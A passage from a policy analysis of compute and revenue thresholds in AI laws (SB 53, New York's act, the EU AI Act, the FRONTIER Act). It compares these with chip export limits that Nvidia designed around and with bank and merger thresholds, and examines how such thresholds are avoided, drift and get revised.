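A large company can sometimes profit from a rule that costs it money. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this raising rivals' costs. If the $5 million duty applied to every developer, Birch, the invented laboratory with $12 billion in revenue, would recover the cost at a 20 percent profit if $25 million in sales moved to it from weaker competitors. Those sales equal 0.2 percent of Birch's revenue and less than a third of what the start-up Cedar earns.

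There is some evidence that regulation can help the largest firms against smaller rivals. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation, while its main rivals opposed it. The law restricted marketing, which a challenger needs more than the market leader does. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* cites research linking regulation to a higher failure rate among small firms but not among large ones. In a simulation of the Dodd-Frank rules, Alvero and colleagues found that banks with more than $50 billion in assets gained market share despite facing the strictest requirements, because medium-sized banks limited their growth to avoid the rules and fewer small banks entered the market.

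A company's support for a rule is weak evidence about its motive. Philip Morris may also have wanted the respectability of a regulated business, and a developer that already writes safety reports loses little by supporting a law that requires them. The banks in the Dodd-Frank study gained market share in the simulation, yet the industry spent years lobbying for lighter rules. In the French model, regulation benefited small firms at the same time as it hurt large ones.

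An exemption for small firms also removes most of the advantage. If the duty starts at $500 million in revenue, Birch pays and Cedar doesn't, so any customers who switch because of the duty will switch to Cedar. Mid-sized firms may be worst off. American companies with around 500 employees spend about 47 percent more per employee on compliance than small ones and 18 percent more than large ones, according to a summary the researchers wrote for Fortune (2024). A Cato Institute research brief (2024) attributes this pattern to fixed costs, which large firms spread more widely, and to exemptions, which protect small firms. It found no sign that uneven enforcement was responsible.

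So the argument is strongest against rules with no size test or a very low one. It fits the trade groups that asked California to drop the size test from SB 53 better than it fits Anthropic's proposals, which kept one. It doesn't fit OpenAI, Google and Meta's opposition to SB 1047, which would have exempted most of their smaller rivals.

New York requires large developers to share the cost of the office that supervises them. This gives companies already covered a small, direct financial reason to want a lower threshold, whatever they think about safety. If the office cost $10 million a year and five companies split it equally, adding a sixth would save each of the five about $330,000 a year.

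### Too few AI developers for a bunching test

There are too few AI developers to test for bunching statistically. The French study had about 200,000 manufacturers, while Epoch AI's 2025 list has 12 developers. Suppose the general spread of company sizes predicted 0.3 developers with revenue between $475 million and $500 million. There would be at least one in that range by chance about a quarter of the time, so finding one would not be proof of bunching.

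Compute measurements are also too rough. Given the typical error in estimates from test scores, a model that Epoch AI estimates used 8 × 10^25 operations could easily have used anywhere between 3.6 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26, so no one could tell whether its developer had stopped just short of the 10^26 threshold. By 2030 there may be enough models above 10^26 for a proper test, but researchers would need developers' real figures.

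The banking and French results also come from companies that mostly grow slowly. Training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so a leading developer that halved its planned run to stay below 10^26 would fall about five months behind the trend, and would have to cut its next model's run too. That is a large setback to accept to avoid reports costing a few million dollars.

A large company with a modest AI programme is more likely to stay just under the compute threshold, because its sales already exceed California's revenue threshold. If it planned a single run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations, it could cut the run by a little over 5 percent, lose almost no quality and avoid all reporting. This would usually do little harm, because such a company is seldom at the frontier. Outsiders would also find the cut very hard to detect.

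Evidence about AI firms therefore has to come from comparing what individual companies planned before a rule with what they did afterwards. This is easier with chipmakers, which publish specifications and have designed products to fit just under export limits.

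## How chipmakers and AI developers have behaved near thresholds

The evidence that companies design around thresholds is strong for chips and almost non-existent for AI models.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In late August 2022, the US Commerce Department told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell their most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia had expected about $400 million in quarterly sales there, according to Fortune (2023).

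The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed with a general rule on 7 October. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, explained that it restricted only chips that could both perform more than 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). BIS meant to cover only the most advanced chips then in existence, and the limits were close to the specifications of Nvidia's A100, which performs 312 trillion operations per second and exchanges data at 600 GB/s.

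A chip was restricted only if it met both tests, so Nvidia needed only to bring the data transfer rate below the 600 GB/s limit. It offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculates as fast as the A100 but transfers data at 400 GB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*. It later sold them the H800, a version of its newer H100 that was also below the limit.

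An Nvidia spokesperson said publicly that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit (Euronews, 2022). The avoidance was legal, and the evidence for it is about as strong as such evidence gets, because Nvidia made the chip for one market, changed the specification named in the rule, and explained why.

The slower connection made the chip somewhat less useful. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so slower links leave the chips idle for longer. Engineers can reduce the delay by arranging the work so that less data has to move. BIS came to believe that such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s.

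### The 2023 rewrite

In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and restated the performance limit as "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. On this measure, the old limit of 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits is 4,800. BIS also added a test of performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to CSET, a data-centre chip needs a full licence for China if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 and the chip's performance density is at least 5.92.

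The A800 scores 4,992 on total processing performance, so the rule covered it once the data-exchange test was removed. Dividing that score by the chip's area of 826 square millimetres gives a density of about 6.04. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the density test would capture both the A800 and the H800. The density cut-off is only 2 percent below the A800's density, which suggests that officials had this chip in mind when they chose the number.

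BIS also meant the density test to "preempt future workarounds" (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). If the only limit had been a score of 4,800, Nvidia could have made a chip half as powerful and sold customers twice as many. Under the density test, a chip that scores 2,400 needs an area of more than 405 square millimetres to avoid the full licence. Larger chips cost more to make, and less dense designs usually use more electricity for the same work.

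BIS guarded against several other ways to avoid the controls. Exporters had to notify BIS before selling certain chips just below the limits to China, and BIS then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. BIS extended the controls to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. Manufacturers could not avoid the limits by putting several weaker chips on one circuit board, because the rule already added their performance together.

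Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a total processing performance of 2,368. For a chip with its performance density, about 2.9, the notification requirement began at 2,400, so the H20 was 1.3 percent below the threshold. It also has very fast memory, which helps a model answer users quickly, and none of the 2023 tests measured memory speed.

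The US government restricted Nvidia's H20 anyway in April 2025, then began licensing sales to some buyers in July. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in its second quarter, although it sold some of the stock elsewhere. By designing chips to the limit, Nvidia had kept each generation on the Chinese market for about a year, which was probably well worth the effort because sales were worth hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter.

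### A limit drawn around existing chips

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). BIS then wrote limits to match. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s.

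The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the limits as roughly at their level. Based on their published speeds, the H200 scores about 15,800 and the MI325X about 20,900. BIS set the 2026 limits to fit existing chips, a reversal of 2022, when Nvidia adapted a chip to meet the limit.

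BIS also made it much harder to design another chip for the Chinese market. Chips qualify only if they were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The exporter must explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before shipment. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers.

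These conditions protect against chips designed to fall just under a limit better than another numerical limit would, but they leave a lot to officials' discretion. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. By mid-November it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government didn't need to restrict the older chips further, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

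The Commerce Department was more worried about rented chips. In November it announced a temporary rule to limit access through data centres in other countries, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. CSET had described this gap in 2023. BIS restricted the A800 within a year of its launch but took about three years to act on rental, perhaps because a changed specification is easier to write into a rule than a changed business arrangement.

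### No documented case among AI developers

There seems to be no public evidence that any developer has kept a training run below 10^25 or 10^26 operations to avoid a law. No company has admitted doing this, and no leaked plan shows a run cut short for that reason.

This absence proves little by itself, since the leading developers keep their compute figures secret. But the available estimates show no sign of developers avoiding the thresholds. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the European threshold of 10^25. A company trying to stay just below the threshold would have had no reason to stop so early, so DeepSeek's limited supply of chips is a better explanation. Saudi Aramco's Metabrain is slightly above the threshold, where a company worried about the EU law would least want to be, though Aramco may never have planned to offer it in Europe.

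GPT-5 may look like the strongest example of a developer reducing training compute in response to thresholds. Transformer reported that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, and governments were adopting compute thresholds at the time.

Cost and technique explain the reduction better. OpenAI had found that it could greatly improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Spending more on this stage made more sense than building another very large model that was slow and expensive to run. OpenAI charged outside developers $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $1.25 for GPT-5.

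The dates also don't fit a legal motive. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Trump had already revoked the executive order, and Newsom had not yet signed SB 53. OpenAI could have been preparing for SB 53, but Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so a second model of that size would probably have been below the bill's 10^26 threshold. The European duties had just begun, but GPT-5 was almost certainly above their 10^25 threshold even with the smaller run.

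The closest thing to avoidance on record is when Meta narrowed its own voluntary safety framework, which did not involve changing how it trained its models.

### What counts as training compute

A developer may be able to stay under a compute threshold without training a smaller model by leaving some of the computation out of the total. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine several techniques that improve a model while adding little to its official compute. They describe what developers could do but don't accuse anyone of doing it.

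Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected data, is the simplest example. Biden's executive order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward the computing threshold. California's definition, reproduced by CounselStack, includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". New York's amended law and the FRONTIER Act have nearly the same wording. Under these definitions, a developer can't avoid the threshold by declaring a model finished and then training it further.

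The computation used in reinforcement learning is harder to count because much of it goes into producing attempts. Suppose a model writes eight attempts at each problem, all of the same length, and the developer trains it on the best one. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 16 for the eight attempts. Training on one attempt takes about six. So about 16 of every 22 operations, or 73 percent, go into writing.

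If pre-training took 8 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning took 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. A developer that counted only the operations that directly changed the model's parameters would report about 8.8 × 10^25. California's law refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes the model's attempts at tasks, but no court has ruled on this.

Synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, raises the same difficulty. A recital to the EU AI Act counts the computation used to generate it toward the training total. The American definitions don't cover this computation explicitly, so a company could argue that generating the data, like scanning books, isn't part of the training run.

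| Computation | EU AI Act | California, amended New York law and FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Later training by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Attempts written during reinforcement learning | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, according to a recital | No express rule |
| Training the larger model that a distilled model imitates | No express rule | No express rule |
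| Original training of another firm's model | Separate test under the Commission's guidelines | Unclear |
| Answering users | Does not count | Does not count |

Companies that adapt another firm's model face especially awkward uncertainty about whether a law covers them. SB 1047 would have covered a company that fine-tuned a covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The Commission uses its one-third rule. California's current law sets no such threshold, and Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether New York's version covers them.

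Some techniques reduce the compute needed to train a model, so even an accurate total doesn't account for them. A developer can train a small model and then enlarge it, keeping much of what it has learned. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute. A model that would take 1.5 × 10^26 operations from scratch might then take between 3.6 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26. They suggest that regulators adjust for the saving, but that range is too wide to be much use in a statute. They also acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates weren't designed to measure this.

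A developer can also let a model work longer on each answer. By the same paper's estimates, spending 100 to 1,000 times more computation on answers can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^26. The extra computation is too expensive for a popular chatbot, but someone who needs only a few very good answers could afford it. Lawmakers trying to prevent catastrophes should worry about that kind of user.

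Legislators would struggle to count the computation a model uses after its release, because the amount depends on what users ask. A capability test that gave the model plenty of time to work would measure the danger more directly.

### What New York lost with its distillation clause

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distilling a small model from a larger one, or reusing a model in similar ways, can cut the compute needed by up to about tenfold.

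Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It then uses this model to write 10 trillion tokens of text, which takes 10^25 operations, and trains a model with 50 billion parameters on that text, which takes 3 × 10^24. If the operations used to generate the synthetic data count, as the EU recital provides, the small model's total is 1.3 × 10^25, just above the European threshold. Even that total is far below the American threshold.

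The clause that New York dropped would have made the small distilled model a frontier model regardless of its compute. Under the amended act, the laboratory is still a frontier developer because it trained the large model, and it must publish a framework if its revenue exceeds $500 million. But neither its framework nor its pre-release reports have to cover the distilled model, which may be the one that most customers use.

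The clause on distilled models would have had less effect on outsiders who copy a leading model cheaply. The original act's $100 million spending test would have exempted a start-up that distilled a rival's model for $10 million and built nothing else. By dropping the clause, New York mainly lost coverage of the big laboratories' own smaller models.

Distillation can also be difficult to prove. A developer might train on millions of answers bought from a rival's service, or on ordinary web pages that happen to contain some of those answers. A revived clause would have to define how much training on another model's answers makes a model count as distilled. It could apply first to developers that distil their own models, since they have records of what they did.

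### Whether the anti-avoidance clauses work

Counting affiliates' sales together works well against the simplest way to stay under a threshold, which is to put an AI laboratory in a subsidiary with low sales. California's definition covers companies that control one another directly or indirectly, but it doesn't define control. A large technology company could therefore own 40 percent of a laboratory, supply all its chips and argue that the two are separate. The FRONTIER Act also has a drafting mistake that seems to leave out direct control.

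These clauses combine affiliates' revenue, and in the federal bill their spending, but not their compute. A group could have one subsidiary train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another train it further with 2 × 10^25. The second subsidiary would have a frontier model only if it had to count the original run. Courts could require it to do so, but then an unrelated company that lightly adapted someone else's frontier model would also become a frontier developer. A rule that combined compute only among affiliates would avoid this problem.

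The clauses on later training close the gap they target if developers report honestly, but the AI laws require no outside check comparable to the laboratory tests that BIS requires for chips.

The FRONTIER Act's rolling 36-month test protects well against shifting sales between calendar years. The U.S. House text requires companies to recalculate their totals every month, so moving a sale from December to January can postpone coverage by only a month.

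The long period can also keep a company covered long after it cuts its spending. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million a month on AI development throughout 2027 and nothing afterwards, while its revenue stays high enough to meet the other test. It would remain a large frontier developer until 1 April 2030, when its spending over the period would fall to $900 million. That seems reasonable if its old models are still in use, but rather harsh if it has withdrawn them.

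Of these defences, only designation by a regulator can directly cover a capable model that was cheap to train. The European Commission could designate a distilled model or an efficient one like DeepSeek-V3, while the definitions in the American texts have no equivalent. But designation works only if the regulator acts, and the Commission doesn't yet seem to have designated any AI model.

AI legislators could also adopt a notification band like BIS's. A short confidential notice for any run above 5 × 10^25 operations would take a developer little work, and regulators could use the notices to see whether companies were stopping just short of 10^26.

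### Why developers want to be at the frontier

Nvidia had to stay below the export limits to keep selling to China. AI developers that cross a compute threshold can still sell everywhere, but they have to write reports and publish a framework. Cooley notes that California's penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, while Heim and Koessler estimate the chip cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million. A company willing to spend that much on one model is unlikely to make the model worse to avoid the paperwork.

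Customers pay for capable models, and investors fund companies they expect to build them. Safe Superintelligence reportedly raised billions without a product, and it probably could not have done so if it had promised to stay below the frontier. When xAI launched Grok-3, it advertised using ten times the compute of earlier leading models. Researchers also like to work where there is the most computing power.

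However, these rewards come from being ahead, and compute is only one way to get ahead. A developer that finds a cheaper method will use it whether or not a law exists, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5. The resulting model may then fall below a threshold without anyone having tried to avoid it.

The incentives to train past the threshold are weaker for a company that sells mainly on price, which could stop at 9.5 × 10^25 operations without disappointing its customers. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and the regulator must publish a list of those that have filed. The list will provide a little more evidence about which companies accept being covered.

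## What it takes to revise a threshold

A compute threshold goes out of date even if no developer tries to avoid it. The largest training runs keep growing, so more models cross a fixed threshold each year. Developers also learn to train more efficiently, so a model with the same abilities needs less compute each year and may fall below the threshold. If legislators don't update the threshold, it covers more and more unremarkable models and misses some of the dangerous ones it was meant to cover.

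### Drift in two directions

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, a threshold equal to the compute of today's largest run would be a tenth of the largest run's compute in about 17 months, and less than a six-hundredth in four years. Because of this growth, forecasters expect dozens of models above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

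Gains in efficiency are harder to measure. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months, and warns that SB 53's threshold will drift away from the capability it was supposed to capture. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would halve three times in four years, so a capability that took 10^26 operations would take 1.25 × 10^25, only a little above the European threshold.

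A doubling time of sixteen months is probably too long for language models. It matches what OpenAI found in 2020 for image classifiers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites the usual estimate for language models, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, as a doubling every eight months, or 2.83-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year.

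| Assumed rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute after four years for an ability that took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 16 months | 1.7-fold | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Low end of the range | 2-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8-fold | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| High end of the range | 6-fold | 7.7 × 10^22 |

With the eight-month figure, the ability drops below the European threshold in a little over two years.

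Even a steady yearly rate is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced an older network design with the transformer and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger runs, so part of the measured progress may result from spending more on compute. If so, developers of small models gain less than the table suggests, and capable models will fall below the thresholds more slowly.

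Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses rates at which efficiency improves about threefold a year and the computation a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold. At those rates, matching the abilities of a model that cost $70 million to train would cost about $300,000 four years later. The paper adds that automating AI research could make efficiency improve faster.

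It is still unclear which way a regulator should move the threshold. Heim and Koessler describe a dilemma in which lowering the threshold as efficiency improves keeps it at the same level of capability but covers more and more start-ups and academics. They think the threshold might need to fall at most as fast as efficiency improves, because a given capability can become less dangerous as society learns to defend itself. Cheaper chips let more developers afford to train a model with 10^26 operations but don't change what that model can do, so a regulator who raises the threshold because chips are cheaper accepts more risk to reduce paperwork.

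### Eight years to change a bank threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied its stricter rules to banks with at least $50 billion in assets and did not adjust the figure for inflation or growth. By 2014 Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor who led its work on bank regulation, thought the threshold was too low and suggested $100 billion. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Act is named after, came to think so too. He joined the board of Signature Bank in 2015.

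Silicon Valley Bank wanted a higher threshold as well. In 2015 its chief executive, Greg Becker, wrote to the Senate Banking Committee that banks like his did not pose systemic risks. The bank had about $40 billion in assets at the time, so a higher threshold would let it grow more before crossing it. It reportedly spent more than $500,000 on federal lobbying between 2015 and 2018.

Dodd-Frank already let the Federal Reserve raise, but not lower, the threshold for some requirements, such as living wills, if a council of financial regulators recommended it. The council seems never to have made that recommendation. The power also didn't extend to stress tests or the main capital and liquidity rules, so changing those thresholds took a new statute.

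In May 2018, Congress passed a bill that raised the general threshold to $250 billion. The vote was 67 to 31 in the Senate and 258 to 159 in the House. Banks with less than $100 billion in assets left the stricter regime at once. Those between $100 billion and $250 billion would leave 18 months later, unless the Federal Reserve chose to keep rules for them. About two dozen banks were between the old and new thresholds, including American Express, BB&T and SunTrust. Before the bill passed, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would slightly increase the chance of a bank in the $100 billion to $250 billion group failing.

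If Congress had tied the $50 billion threshold to the size of the American economy from 2010 on, it would have reached about $69 billion by 2018. Instead, it stayed the same for eight years and then rose fivefold.

Silicon Valley Bank had more than $200 billion in assets by the end of 2021. It failed on 10 March 2023, after rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds and depositors had withdrawn $42 billion in a day. Signature Bank failed two days later.

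Whether the 2018 change caused the first failure is still disputed. The Federal Reserve's review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, attributed the failure mainly to the bank's managers and the Fed's supervisors, but also to the looser rules that followed the 2018 law. By its calculation, the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the easily sold assets required under the old liquidity rule in December 2022, and 17 percent short in February 2023. Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, who had overseen the looser rules, denied that they contributed. Defenders of the change also point out that the Fed's 2022 stress tests didn't include a sharp rise in interest rates, and that examiners had found many of the bank's problems without forcing it to fix them.

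Barr's calculation is good evidence that the old rules would have made the bank hold more liquid assets, but not that the bank would have survived, since hardly any bank could pay out a quarter of its deposits in a day. The statute also isn't solely to blame, because it let the Fed keep strict rules for banks above $100 billion, and the Fed itself loosened most of them in 2019.

The rules were also slow to catch up with the bank's growth. Because of transition periods, its first Fed stress test would have been in 2024, about three years after it passed $100 billion. AI developers can grow much faster than that.

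### A merger threshold that moves every year

Congress set the main size threshold for reporting American mergers at $15 million in 1976 and left it there for more than 20 years, while consumer prices roughly tripled. The law that raised it to $50 million in 2001 also required the Federal Trade Commission to adjust that figure every year from 2005, in line with the country's gross national product. Each new figure takes effect 30 days after official publication. The threshold reached $133.9 million in 2026. It can also fall, as it did in 2010, from $65.2 million to $63.4 million, after the economy shrank.

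Companies have little to gain from lobbying over this arithmetic, and their lawyers can predict the next figure fairly closely. But a formula only carries forward the original judgment about where to set the threshold. Wollmann found that once companies no longer had to report deals below $50 million, more of them bought direct competitors. If $50 million was too high in 2001, every adjusted threshold since then has been too high as well.

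A formula of this kind would suit the dollar thresholds in AI laws. Anthropic's framework would raise its $500 million figure with inflation, while California's $500 million stays fixed until the legislature changes it. The formula would suit compute thresholds much less well, because no statistical office measures training efficiency. If a legislature assumed that efficiency doubled each year, its threshold after four years would be 81 times as high as if it had assumed sixfold yearly gains.

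### Who can change the AI thresholds

President Biden's executive order told the Commerce Department to replace its placeholder numbers and then update them regularly. In September 2024 the department proposed a reporting rule that kept 10^26, but Trump revoked the order before the rule became final. South Korea's compute threshold is in a decree, so its government can change the number without passing a new statute. Four other texts divide the power in different ways:

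| Text | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, by yearly regulation | Up or down, but the $100 million cost test remains | When the regulation does |
| SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | Up or down | Usually the January after the bill passes |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, by delegated act | Up or down | After three to six months, if neither Parliament nor the Council objects |
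| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An under secretary of commerce, by regulation | Up only | At least 180 days after the final rule |

### California swaps a power for a report

SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the bill digest on LegiPlex. But Arnold and Bernardo wrote that the final bill had no updating mechanism except an inflation adjustment. They may have meant the $100 million cost test, which the agency could not change.

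The cost test would have limited the agency's power to cover more models. At Heim and Koessler's chip prices, no training run below 10^26 operations costs $100 million, so lowering the compute threshold would have added no models. Raising it could have exempted some. The agency could have acted quickly, but developers could have faced a new definition every year, and a company slightly above the threshold would have known which officials to lobby.

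An earlier version of SB 53 let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. In September 2025 legislators replaced that power with yearly advice from the California Department of Technology, which made the revenue threshold harder to change. The same amendments raised that threshold to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed both changes among those made to address opposition.

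The department's first report is due on 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's schedule of official reports, lists another as due every January with no end date. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. It may publish them with the senders' names, which would make this stage of the lobbying unusually easy to follow.

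The statute, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology, requires the department to consider comments and the thresholds in federal law and international standards. The department should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will cover it. If a federal law or regulation contains a definition consistent with the state law's purposes, the department must align its recommendation with that definition.

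The list doesn't specifically include whether models below the threshold have become dangerous. The department must consider recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes, so it could raise the question itself. But the statute calls for a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models "at the frontier" and a definition of large developers that applies to well-resourced ones. Read literally, these goals favour raising the compute threshold as the leading models grow, even if models behind the frontier can do more harm than before.

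According to Arnold and Bernardo, legislators often deny agencies the power to revise thresholds because they worry that a change may surprise companies, that the agency may extend the law far beyond its purpose, or that it may lack the expertise. Arnold and Bernardo's remedies include reviews on a fixed schedule, criteria written into the law, public comment and a clause stating the law's purpose. California adopted most of these remedies but gave no agency the power to make changes.

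If the department recommended a new threshold in January 2027 and the legislature passed it that autumn, an ordinary California statute would take effect in January 2028. During 2027, at the central rates, the largest training run would grow fivefold and the compute needed for a given ability would fall by almost two thirds. As the Reason Foundation noted, it is still uncertain whether the department can persuade the legislature.

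The arrangement lets developers rely on the current numbers for at least a year, and it prevents officials from quietly exempting a company, because any change needs a public vote. But legislators can still favour a company, and in 2025 they moved the revenue threshold without explaining who wanted the change.

### Europe has the power and hasn't used it

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary so that it reflects "the state of the art". The Commission does this through a delegated act, a legal measure that it writes itself. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three, but neither can rewrite the text. This process is far faster than passing a new law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the article has no formula for the new number.

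Article 51(3) mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware efficiency. Heim and Koessler think the mention of hardware may be a misunderstanding, since better chips make large runs cheaper without making the models more dangerous. The article also omits two of their main reasons for changing a threshold: better knowledge of which models are risky, and changes in society's ability to cope with them.

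Most of the pressure on the Commission has been to raise the threshold. In January 2025 the French government asked the Commission to update it before the duties began that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July France and Germany were pushing for a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*).

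The governments' reported reason for wanting to raise the threshold to 10^26 was to help local firms, which is stronger evidence of tailoring than anything in the record of how negotiators chose 10^25. The change would exempt Mistral, whose largest model with a public estimate used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. It would also have exempted most of the American models on Epoch AI's 2025 list.

But people with no stake in Mistral wanted a change too. Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 and regular reviews with advice from expert groups. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the heavier duties. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that 10^25 might soon cover far more than the most advanced models.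 MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) summarised this as a call for a higher threshold, though the experts also suggested other remedies, such as thresholds based on capabilities and a faster way for developers to contest the presumption.

Companies also lobbied. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, called for a delegated act setting the threshold at 10^26, ideally before August 2025. It also proposed lighter treatment for companies whose platforms host other firms' models, so it probably came from such a company or someone representing one.

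The Commission has moved slowly. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April it still hadn't committed to an update, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The Commission's late July 2026 version of the Act includes that year's amendments to other articles, but the threshold is still 10^25. The Commission doesn't seem to have adopted a delegated act since then.

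So the procedure that should be fastest has produced no change in more than two years. The delay has at least given developers a stable threshold, and the Commission may have been reluctant to make a change that would look like a favour to Mistral. The experts suggested, among other things, that the Commission could announce enforcement priorities limited to risks specific to the most capable models. That would be quicker than a delegated act, but Parliament and the Council would have no veto, and companies above 10^25 would still formally have the duties. It would also give officials the most discretion to treat a particular firm leniently.

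### The FRONTIER Act's one-way power

Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce could raise but not lower the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The under secretary's office would have to review them at least every two years, decide whether an increase was warranted, and publish its reasons. Each increase would go through the usual federal process of public notice and comment, and could not take effect until 180 days after the final rule.

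There is a decent case for a raise-only power. A start-up below the thresholds would know that it could become covered only by growing or by an act of Congress. The limit would also stop an administration from lowering a threshold to cover a small AI company it disliked, a real concern after Florida's treatment of Disney. And the power addresses the growth in training runs, which would otherwise subject more and more developers to duties meant for a handful.

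The bill tells the under secretary to take advances in efficiency into account and choose the thresholds "best calculated" to cover developers whose work presents catastrophic risk and leave out the others. Those advances are the main reason a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations might become dangerous. If that happened, the under secretary could refuse to raise the threshold but could not lower it to cover the model. States might not be able to cover the model either, because the bill would override their closely related laws.

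Mistakes would also be hard to undo. If the office raised the compute threshold to 10^27 and a model at 4 × 10^26 then turned out to be dangerous, the text would not clearly allow the office to lower the threshold back to 10^26. The office could try to repeal its own regulation, but a company could argue in court that the repeal was a forbidden decrease. The 2018 bank law, by contrast, let the Federal Reserve reapply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion.

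Lobbying would mostly be for a higher threshold, because every covered company could gain from an increase and a campaign to lower the number could succeed only in Congress. With so few companies covered, an increase could also exempt just one of them. Suppose the lowest-spending developer in the top tier has spent $11 billion over three years and the others have each spent more than $15 billion. Raising the spending test from $10 billion to $12 billion would free only that developer from the outside assessment. The duty to publish reasons would make such a favour easier to spot but wouldn't rule it out.

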